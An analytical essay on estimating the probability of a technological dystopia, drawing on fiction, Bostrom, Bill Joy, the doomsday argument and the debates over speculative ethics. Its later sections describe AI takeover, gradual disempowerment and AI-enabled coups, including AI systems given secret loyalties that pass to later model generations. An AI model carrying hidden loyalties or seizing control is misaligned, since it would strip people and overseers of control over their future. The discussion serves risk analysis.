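# Estimating the probability that humanity ends in a technological dystopia

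## What a technological dystopia is, and what a probability of one means

A technological dystopia is a future in which people survive but live badly because of technology that humans made, with little prospect of escape. Novelists described such worlds long before anyone estimated how likely they were. Since about 2000, a small number of computer scientists, philosophers, economists and forecasters have estimated, as a percentage, the chance that humanity ends up in one, or in some wider class of disaster that includes one, and have compared it with the chance of something better. These percentages are often hard to compare with each other because they concern different events over different periods, and only some count human extinction.

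A technological dystopia meets three conditions. Life is bad for most people, not only for a persecuted minority. Technology that humans built is the cause, which rules out an ice age or a natural plague. And the situation is hard to reverse, so the people living in it cannot realistically vote, fight or invent their way out. Researchers call a situation this stable "lock-in". Extinction is a different disaster, because no one survives it. A benign future is any long-run outcome that is good on balance for those living in it, from an improved version of the present to something near the best possible.

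### Four test cases

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room where the Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Most of them like it. Vashti, the main character, lectures to distant audiences, knows several thousand people through a screen, and believes she is growing more spiritual. But she sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture goes badly. The authorities kill infants who seem likely to grow up strong, and they punish rule-breakers by putting them out on the surface to die. The bones of earlier rebels lie around the exits. Vashti's son Kuno complains that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so, and nobody alive understands the whole of it.

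Life in Forster's story is bad, on most views of what a life needs, and human technology made it so. Nobody in the story ever reforms the Machine, so the dystopia counts as "hard to reverse", which concerns what people can do. It does not count as "permanent", which concerns how long the dystopia lasts, because the Machine eventually wears out. The city dies with it, but Kuno, who is dying too, says that he has met people on the surface who will carry on. An estimator has to say whether the probability is for a dystopia that is hard to reverse or for a permanent one, because a system that nobody can reform may still be fragile.

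A happy population makes a harder case. In chapter 16 of OpenTextBC's *Brave New World* (2014), an online edition of Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel, Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe, explains his society to three misfits. The state grows people in bottles, in castes, and conditions each caste to like its work. A drug, soma, relieves any remaining unhappiness. People get everything they want because they want only what is available. The Controllers have tried alternatives. They settled 22,000 members of the highest caste on Cyprus, where a civil war broke out within six years and killed 19,000 of them. They also gave Ireland a four-hour working day, which led to unrest and a jump in soma consumption. They restrict science, since any discovery might upset the arrangement, and send independent minds to remote islands. Mond calls the result the "stablest equilibrium in history".

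The society in Huxley's *Brave New World* is clearly a product of technology and hard to reverse. Whether life there is bad depends on what makes a life go badly. If only feelings matter, it is a benign future, though even Mond, one of its rulers, grants that *Othello* is better than the entertainments that replaced it. If getting what one wants matters, it still does well, although the state shaped those wants to match what it supplies. If a life also needs freedom, truth or strong attachments, nearly everyone there is badly off and unable to notice. Surveying the inhabitants would not help, because conditioning determined their answers. It seems fairest to count Huxley's world as a dystopia, since its comfort depends on removing people's capacity to object. But a probability that includes such futures will be higher than one restricted to misery, so readers who would exclude them need to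 know how much they contribute.

Suppose that a regime like Nazi Germany ruled the whole world, with modern surveillance to help it, and collapsed after twelve years, as Nazi Germany did. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an "endurable" global risk, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that many individuals and persecuted peoples would never recover. The twelve-year tyranny does not meet the definition of a technological dystopia because it turned out to be reversible, even though life was bad and technology helped to make it so. Nobody living in its third year could have known that it would end, but they could have looked at whether anything blocked the usual ways in which regimes end, such as revolt, defeat, or a quarrel over the succession.

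The last case is an AI takeover that leaves humans comfortable. AI systems gain control of the world, nobody can take it back, and the systems keep people housed, healthy and entertained. Human technology caused this, but the lives might be rather good. Unlike Huxley's citizens, these people could keep their own minds and wishes, though they would not be in charge of anything. Someone who thinks that living under permanent guardians is bad in itself will call this a dystopia, but on most other views it isn't one. Most people in history had no say in who ruled them, and few would conclude from this alone that their lives were bad. Even so, humanity would no longer decide what it becomes, and describing that enormous loss takes a second concept.

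### Dystopia in Bostrom's classification

Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord later defined existential catastrophe similarly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom divides existential risks into the four categories below, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. Their definitions use "posthuman" to describe a society of beings to whom technology has given longer lives and much greater mental and physical powers.

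| Category | What happens | Examples that bear on dystopia |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster | None, since nobody survives |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity can never become posthuman | A stable world government that stops progress, as in *Brave New World* |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but a very narrow and poor version of what was possible | A repressive global regime; a superintelligence with faulty goals |
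| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what people value | Evolutionary pressure that erodes core values |

Three of the four rows include dystopias, but each of those rows also includes futures that are not dystopias. One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which humanity never reaches a posthuman world because the transition proves too difficult. People in that future might live decently for a million years, and better than they do now, but Bostrom would still count it as an existential disaster. He compares what happens with what could have happened, while the definition of dystopia depends on how people actually live. The comfortable AI takeover may well be a shriek without being a dystopia for the same reason.

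Bostrom's subjective opinion is that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. The 25 percent covers all four categories and has no deadline. He judges crunches much less likely than bangs and says that the shriek scenarios have "substantial probability", but he gives no separate figures, so we can't derive the chance of dystopia from the total.

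He does describe a direct way to calculate the opposite number, the chance of success, by giving each disaster a probability, adding these up, and subtracting the sum from one. This works only if the list includes the disasters that people survive. For example, if extinction has a 10 percent chance, technological dystopia 15 percent, other lasting bad outcomes (such as a collapse into permanent poverty) 5 percent, and a benign future 70 percent, then humanity has a 90 percent chance of survival but only a 70 percent chance of a good future. Someone who hears only about the 10 percent chance of extinction will probably misjudge the chance of a good future.

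The two aims can also conflict in practice. Bostrom lists surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would help governments enforce bans on dangerous inventions. In a footnote he concedes that dictatorial regimes could use it too, and he recommends letting citizens monitor the people who run it. A worldwide surveillance system might well cut the 10 percent in the example and raise the 15, and we can't tell from the survival figure whether that would be a good trade.

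### Probability for something that can happen only once

The probability of a technological dystopia is harder to interpret than a 30 percent chance of rain, because there are many days but humanity has only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three meanings of probability: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. One account of the physical kind defines probability as frequency, so a coin's chance of heads is the share of its tosses that land heads. This account fails for single events, because a coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. By the same rule, the chance of a permanent dystopia would already be 0 or 100 percent, which would make it useless as an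 estimate.

Forecasters instead report a credence, a probability understood as one person's degree of belief. Credence is traditionally measured by betting price. If someone would be equally happy to buy or sell, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar in the event of a dystopia, that person's credence is 5 percent. This method is impractical for real bets on the end of the world. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there is no chance of collecting, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The winner of a bet on dystopia would be alive to collect, but the money might be worthless, or the regime might object to the claim. The usual solution is to skip the actual bet and ask what price the person considers fair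 to both sides.

A person can reasonably give some credence to an event that was never possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew at the time. So two careful people with different information can hold different credences about dystopia without either having made a mistake.

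They can make arithmetic mistakes, though. A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose someone keeps the other figures above but raises the benign future from 70 to 80 percent, bringing the total to 110. At those prices, this person would pay $1.10 for four tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar, and would lose 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call credences that avoid it coherent. A list that leaves out a possible outcome is not a partition, which is one reason Bostrom adds an entry for "something unforeseen" to every category.

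Coherence is an easy requirement to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person could be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. Probabilities also need to be connected to the world, and estimates of dystopia do this mainly with two tools.

One is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true:

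P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The chance that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is one third. In the invented figures, the chance of dystopia given survival is 15/90, or about 17 percent. An estimator can also rearrange the formula to calculate a probability from two others that are easier to estimate. If a world government has a 20 percent chance of forming and, once formed, a 30 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, this route to dystopia has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. Quoting the 30 percent without its condition would make this route seem five times as likely as it is.

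The other tool is the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 2 out of 40 comparable regimes lasted more than a century, the base rate is 5 percent. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man's chance of living to 80 differs depending on whether he is grouped with males, non-smokers, or philosophy professors who have two vowels in their surname. A worldwide tyranny could be compared, for example, with all dictatorships, only the totalitarian ones, or only those with modern surveillance. Past world governments would be the closest comparison, but there have been none.

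History can provide evidence about dystopia that it cannot provide about extinction. Bostrom warns against taking comfort from humanity's survival so far, because nobody is around to record the cases in which a species like ours died out. People would still be around to record a dystopia, so if ordinary politics tended to produce inescapable tyrannies, somebody should by now be living in one that has lasted a very long time. The absence of such a case is evidence that ordinary politics does not tend to produce them. But this evidence comes from a world without the technologies that worry the forecasters, and it weakens as those technologies arrive.

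Credences are useful mainly for making decisions, where they are used to calculate expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, if there is a 90 percent chance of a future worth +10 and a 10 percent chance of one worth −50, the expected value is 9 − 5 = +4.

### Scoring a forecast

One way forecasters check credences against events is by measuring calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. Stephan Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through an example with 64 yes-or-no predictions. Of the 12 events with a predicted probability of 75 percent, 9 happened, which is exactly 75 percent. Of the 8 with a predicted probability of zero, 2 happened. Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

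The Brier score applies to single forecasts. Glenn Brier devised it at the US Weather Bureau and introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that forecasters were choosing forecasts to improve their scores instead of reporting what they thought. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 5 percent forecast scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if the event fails to happen and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if it happens. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures. On that scale, ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42.

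Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Someone who believes that an event has a probability q, and announces p, can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. With a true belief of 5 percent, announcing 5 percent gives an expected score of 0.0475, while announcing 20 percent gives 0.07. Announcing zero gives 0.05, though, which is barely worse than the truth. For unlikely events the score separates good forecasters from complacent ones very slowly. If a dystopia fails to arrive, the person who said 5 percent scores 0.0025, the person who said 1 percent scores 0.0001, and the person who called the whole idea impossible gets a perfect zero. Telling a 5 percent event from a 1 percent event takes something like a hundred comparable cases.

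A forecast of permanent dystopia also won't give us even one result to score in time to be useful. Forecasts can be scored only after the question resolves, meaning that a stated rule settles the answer, and there is no date on which "permanent" could resolve as yes. A world tyranny in place in 2150 might still fall in 2160 or 2400, just as the twelve-year tyranny eventually fell, so nobody could yet call it permanent. If no tyranny has appeared by 2150, one may still come later. Organisers can ask a narrower question with a deadline, such as whether a single regime will control most of the world in 2100. But that question resolves long after the decisions it might have informed, and it leaves out permanence, which was the reason for asking. Bostrom makes a related point about existential risks in general, that learning by trial and error does not work when the first error is final.

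A forecaster's record on short-range questions is the nearest substitute, and it shows who is careful with numbers. But forecasters build that record on subjects such as elections and rainfall, where base rates exist and feedback comes quickly. Nobody has been able to measure how far that skill carries over to events a century away.

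## Bill Joy's warning in 2000 and the odds behind it

In April 2000, *Wired*, a magazine that usually promoted new technology, published a long warning about it by Bill Joy, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a different kind of danger from nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and a small group with the right knowledge could build them without rare materials or large facilities.

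Most of the essay is about extinction. Its dystopia comes from a passage quoted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave Joy part of the book in autumn 1998, before it was published. The passage describes life after machines have outdone people at everything. The reader learns only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wrote it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called the bombings criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of that one passage and felt he had to confront it.

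### Kaczynski's dilemma

Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. Large systems of machines then do all the work, and people either let them make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

In the drift branch of the dilemma, he thinks people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. He doesn't expect anyone to hand over power deliberately, or the machines to seize it. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complicated for people to make, and switching the machines off would "amount to suicide".

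If people do keep control, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to control the large systems, while ordinary people might control a car or a personal computer. He thinks an elite already controls these systems, but that it would gain better techniques for managing everyone else and would no longer need their labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A soft-hearted elite would look after people, find everyone a wholesome hobby, and give "treatment" to the dissatisfied. It would also have to engineer people biologically or psychologically to tolerate a life without purpose. Kaczynski grants that they might be happy, much like the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*, but compares them to domestic animals.

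The weakest step is the assumption that human control has to mean control by a tiny elite. Kaczynski supports it only by remarking that things are like that today. Large numbers of people could also keep control, through elections, courts, public ownership or many competing firms. His wider manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed, suggests why he left this possibility out. In it, he wrote that a "democratic" industrial system differs little from a dictatorial one when compared with a society that has no industry. Someone who believes that wouldn't treat broad control as a separate case, but most people would. The dilemma may also never arise, because the machines may never become that capable or people may decide not to build them.

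Also, not every outcome in the passage counts as a technological dystopia. Kaczynski declines to guess what the machines would do once in control, so the drift he describes is a loss of control that might resemble the comfortable AI takeover. Under the ruthless and humane elites, most of humanity ends up dead and the survivors are presumably comfortable. Only the soft-hearted elite clearly leaves most people alive and badly off, and only if contented captives count as badly off.

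Turning the dilemma into an estimate requires a probability for each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that machines have an 80 percent chance of outdoing people at everything. If they do, drift has a 25 percent chance, elite control 25 percent and broad control 50 percent. The chance of either drift or elite control is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. If half of those futures are lasting and bad for the people in them, the chance of a technological dystopia is 20 percent. Leaving out broad control, as Kaczynski does, doubles these results to 80 and 40 percent.

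### The odds Joy borrowed

Joy cites two other people's estimates of the risk rather than calculating his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", while admitting that people had always accused him of optimism.

Neither figure is a probability of the dystopia that troubled Joy, who notes that they leave out many "horrid outcomes" short of extinction. If the chance of extinction is exactly 30 percent, the chance of a technological dystopia could be anything from 0 to 70 percent. Kurzweil's phrase is even harder to use because it is unclear whether people living like Kaczynski's domestic animals would count as having made it through.

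Joy also omits the time frame. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), Ronald Bracewell's review of Leslie's book *The End of the World* in Times Higher Education, quotes Leslie as inclined to put the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". This is probably the source of Joy's 30 percent. Spread evenly over five centuries, a 30 percent risk is about 7 percent per century (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70).

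Bracewell complained that Leslie worked through a long list of dangers, from nuclear war to accidents in high-energy physics, and then merely reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, arguing that the total can't exceed 100 percent. Bracewell was right to object, because correctly combined risks never exceed 100 percent. If three independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of escaping all three is 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the total risk is 27 percent. But better arithmetic would not have helped much, since the individual risks were guesses too.

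Leslie's own estimate changed. In *The end is nigh*, an article published the month before the book, Leslie (1996) put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 40 percent. By 1999, in *Risking human extinction*, Leslie wrote that humans may well have a good chance of surviving that long. The difference between 30 and 40 percent is small for a guess of this kind. It matters more that, as he explains in the 1996 article, he raised his estimate from about 5 percent to 40 because of a single abstract argument.

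### The doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered this argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie became its most prolific advocate. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces it with a hundred numbered cubicles and a fair coin that nobody inside can see. If the coin lands heads, every cubicle gets one occupant. If it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 do. Suppose an occupant then learns that they are in cubicle 7. The chance of being there is 1 in 10 after tails and 1 in 100 after heads, so the occupant's credence in tails should rise from 50 percent to about 91 percent. This relies on the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were random samples from everyone who ever exists.

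In the real case, the cubicle number is replaced by a person's birth rank, meaning their place in the order of all human births. The *Primer* puts this at about 60 billion. Suppose only two futures are possible. In the short one, 200 billion people ever live. In the long one, humanity colonises the galaxy and the total reaches 200 trillion. Suppose also that, based on ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and so on, we give the short future a credence of 1 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating credences, multiplies each future's starting credence by the probability of the observation in that future, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

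| Total number of humans | Credence before | Chance of having this birth rank | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1% | 1 in 200 billion | 5.00 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 91% |
| 200 trillion | 99% | 1 in 200 trillion | 0.495 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9% |

A birth rank of 60 billion is a thousand times more likely in the short future than in the long one, which raises the probability of the short future from 1 percent to 91 percent. The cubicles also give 91 percent, but that is a coincidence. The *Primer* starts from 5 percent, which would become 98 percent.

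Leslie also started from a 5 percent probability of early extinction but raised it only to 40 percent. This multiplies the odds by about 13, from 1:19 to 2:3, whereas the calculation with two futures would multiply them by 1,000. His article includes no calculation for this step, so the 40 percent looks like a compromise between the argument and his other views about the future.

The main objection to the doomsday argument is that it uses only part of the evidence. People know that they exist as well as their birth rank, and a history with a thousand times as many people offers a thousand times as many chances of existing. Under the self-indication assumption, people should therefore weight each possible history by the number of people in it before considering their birth rank. In the example, this weighting lowers the probability of the short future from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent.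 Accounting for birth rank then raises it back to 1 percent, so the doomsday argument has no effect.

The rule also has the strange consequence that anyone who accepts it must strongly favour whichever theory says the universe contains the most people, before looking at any other evidence. Bostrom rejects the rule, and philosophers still disagree about it. The argument supports either 1 percent or 91 percent, depending on an unsettled assumption, so it seems a poor reason to raise an estimate from 5 percent to 40.

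Even if the argument is sound, it provides almost no information about dystopia, because it depends only on how many people live. A tyranny that rules 200 trillion people over its history counts as survival. Suppose the 99 percent probability of a long future consists of 19 percent for dystopia and 80 percent for a benign future. The argument reduces these to about 1.7 and 7.3 percent, leaving their ratio unchanged.

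A tyranny with few subjects could last a very long time even in the "short" future. If 200 billion humans are ever born, 140 billion births remain, which would take about 1,100 years at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year. An elite that cut births to a million a year could rule for 140,000 years before reaching the total. The *Primer* therefore lists a dramatic fall in population among the argument's loopholes.

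### How societies respond

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy the same month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision for extrapolating the technology while leaving out the governments, courts, protesters and customers who might impede it.

Brown and Duguid's main example in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) was nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected every home to have its own small reactor. They add that experts in 1974 still predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Technical problems, protest, regulation and worried neighbours had all slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops met similar resistance in the late 1990s, when boycotts spread and the agricultural company Monsanto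 suspended its research on sterile seeds.

Brown and Duguid also point out that a warning can help prevent what it predicts. They credit this effect to the warnings of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush society. An estimate of the probability of dystopia has to allow for it. If the chance of dystopia is 40 percent when nobody reacts, but there is a 75 percent chance that people react in time and prevent it, the estimate should be 10 percent.

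Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies, and he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as proof that this was possible. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) shared Joy's worry about technologies that copy themselves but rejected this remedy. Joy accepted that enforcement would need inspection on an unprecedented scale and that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action. Like the surveillance that Bostrom recommends, this inspection would be meant to prevent extinction but could make a dystopia easier to build.

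Some of Brown and Duguid's examples are less reassuring than they seem. Nuclear power stalled, but nuclear weapons spread because states competed for them, and Joy feared that kind of race. He also reported that, despite the boycotts, more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other forms of life. Brown and Duguid's remarks about robots are the most outdated. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning abilities of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would be no threat until it could do things like enter a debate, which AI systems now do well.

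The historical evidence also has a more basic limit. Boycotts, strikes and protests work because firms and governments need people, which they no longer do in the world Kaczynski describes. The cases that Brown and Duguid collected show that a society can slow its approach to such a world, but not that it could get out of one.

### Drift without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a fuller theory of drift, based on the loss of that leverage, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because these systems depend on people. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending, so firms mostly make what people want. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which has limited the damage they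 do.

If AI replaces human labour, most people lose their main source of income and with it their influence over what the economy produces. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, like some oil-rich states today. AI systems can produce and spread culture whether or not it benefits its human audience.

This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because firms and states that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't. In Kaczynski's scenario, people drift into dependence on machines because they like the results, whereas here they might see the problem and still be unable to stop it. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost work, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

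Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say in where society goes. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential, though it need not be a dystopia. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy, or live under a state that treats them as a nuisance to manage. This fits the definition of a technological dystopia if people survive it.

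They give no probability of their own for either kind, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an "additional 50% chance" that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the following decade. Like Leslie's figure, Critch's covers only extinction.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes this theory much as Brown and Duguid criticized Joy. In the theory, all the feedback loops make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to act on what they believe AI will do, perhaps well before AI does it, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail.

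Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail, but Jedlička seems right that a realistic scenario should still include it. Including it probably makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but a major social conflict over AI could also end in tyranny, so a good outcome doesn't necessarily become more likely. Jedlička concludes that the future could unfold in more ways than these scenarios allow, but gives no probabilities for them.

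Another objection is that people could stop working and live well on their investments. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment, because losing power to factory owners is much less severe than being unable to afford food.

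### Elite control through a coup

Kaczynski never explains how his elite comes to control the machines. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes several ways this could happen, including in established democracies. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced them could be built to obey one person.

A head of state might fill the army and the civil service with such AI systems. The head of an AI company might have its AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, including those the military eventually used. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. Forethought, a research organisation, notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so the plotters might need only a fraction of a country's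 forces. Strikes would achieve little afterwards because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI.

Forethought's summary of the argument contains no probability. A coup would lead to dystopia only if the regime also escaped effective foreign opposition, lasted, and treated people badly, so even a good estimate of the probability of a coup would not be an estimate for dystopia. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours multiplies the probabilities of steps like these to estimate the chance of permanent tyranny.

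Forethought thinks precautions could reduce the danger substantially. AI developers could train their systems to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough of it to seize power. Forethought accepts the risk that a leader bent on taking power would remove these safeguards first, but argues that no leader could remove all of them alone, and that some leaders will never try to seize power without a clear opportunity. This argument is more convincing for a country with independent courts than for one whose ruler already controls them.

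Rivals with equally capable AI would be another obstacle to a coup. Forethought considers the risk especially high when one project is far ahead, and advises against merging projects unless other dangers make it necessary. But competition between firms and between states also drives gradual disempowerment, so merging the leading projects might slow disempowerment while making a coup easier. Broad control, the possibility that Kaczynski left out, requires protection against both. Forethought proposes that several independent groups share access to the strongest systems, while Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent ordinary people's interests.

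A coup could also lead to machine control. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust systems that hardly anyone else can check, and if those systems have other goals, the new ruler may soon lose power to them. Adding a probability for coups to a probability for AI takeover would count such futures twice.

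## The nanotechnology dispute over whether a feared future must first be shown likely

Joy warned about what nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, might lead to, although nobody had shown that those outcomes were likely. Over the next few years, some philosophers argued that such futures deserve serious attention only if there is evidence that they are likely. Others argued that a terrible enough possibility deserves attention without that evidence, which would make estimating the probability of a dystopia much less important than it seems.

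### How an "if" disappears

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to arguments that start with a mere possibility and end with a demand for action. One of his examples concerns devices that connect a brain to a computer. According to the argument, if these devices develop far enough, machines will be able to read people's minds. People will then lose the privacy of their thoughts, so society needs to start protecting it now. Nordmann mentions a November 2006 conference where legal and data-protection experts discussed whether brain images need privacy protection, on the assumption that they capture a person's state of mind.

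Both "if" claims could be true without supporting the conclusion, because neither implies that the devices will ever develop that far. Nordmann calls this mistake "foreshortening the conditional". It amounts to quoting a conditional probability without its condition. If mind-reading machines have a 2 percent chance of arriving and would then have a 90 percent chance of ending mental privacy, the risk that they end it is 1.8 percent, not 90 percent.

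People forget the "if" more easily when they extrapolate from a trend. In 2002, paralysed patients using such devices could send 2 bits of information a minute. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters, and according to the draft minutes of one workshop, similar progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that faster spelling doesn't lead to mind-reading, since a thought has meaning and nobody has shown that science can locate it in the brain. The 2020 date proved too early, but in 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster of them about half the speed of conversation. These implants pick up signals for attempted speech, so Nordmann's distinction still holds, but it wasn't foolish to take the trend seriously.

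Nordmann also thinks that ethical concern is scarce and that speculation diverts it from technology already in use. Doctors were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. Companies were developing radio tags and networked computers that could be placed throughout everyday surroundings. In 2007, someone worried about surveillance would probably have learned more from studying radio tags than from speculating about mind-reading devices.

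Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He complains that Bostrom reverses this burden of proof. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann likens this argument to that of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof.

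The comparison seems unfair because Bostrom was asking people only to consider a possibility, not to believe in it. It has also become less convincing, since AI now does a great deal of intellectual work that only people could do in 2007. A society that waited for proof before discussing this would have had little time to prepare. Another future on Nordmann's list, in which factories assemble goods molecule by molecule and create global abundance, still hasn't arrived. His filter would have saved people some attention there, but it would also have led them to overlook AI.

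Nordmann makes an exception for reasonable extrapolations, which he thinks people can recognise by checking, for example, whether they are the basis for research that someone is currently funding. Human-level AI passes that test today because companies raise money expressly to build it. He also accepts imagined futures as thought experiments about what people value, provided nobody mistakes them for forecasts.

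### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), calling speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, which is not necessarily current problems or the most likely future ones. She argued that excluding speculative scenarios from the debate would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects.

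In Roache's account, probability helps determine how much an issue matters, but an issue doesn't have to be shown likely before it is considered. She points out that under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it is bad enough, whereas a rule that admits only "credible" threats can miss it. For example, a 90 percent chance of a harm of size 10 has an expected harm of 9, while a 1 percent chance of a harm of size 10,000 has an expected harm of 100.

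She also notes that people's judgements of likelihood depend partly on whether an outcome is desirable, familiar or apparently under control. Demanding evidence of likelihood first may therefore favour technologies that already feel normal. A monitoring system that grows out of popular consumer products would probably seem less threatening than an unfamiliar implant, even if it were more likely to lead to tyranny.

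Nordmann's point about scarce attention still partly holds despite this reply, because the value of thinking about a problem also depends on how much it helps. If early discussion would halve the expected harm of 9 but remove only a hundredth of the expected harm of 100, it prevents 4.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Distant technologies are often hard to influence usefully because nobody knows what form they will take. Roache's approach also struggles with tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, which can outweigh everything else. The same problem arises with William MacAskill's case for weighing futures by value as well as likelihood.

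Later writers looked for a compromise. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, accepts speculation about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but denies that it is applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which deals mainly with computing, defends speculation because it can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. Both positions are compatible with Nordmann's tolerance for thought experiments. The harder disagreement is over what to do about a scenario once people have imagined it.

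### Jonas and Dupuy on prophecies of doom

Hans Jonas had given a radical answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas wanted people to give prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss, because modern technology puts an enormous amount at stake and people cannot reliably predict its effects. He based this rule on an absolute prohibition on gambling with either the existence or the "essence" of humanity as a whole.

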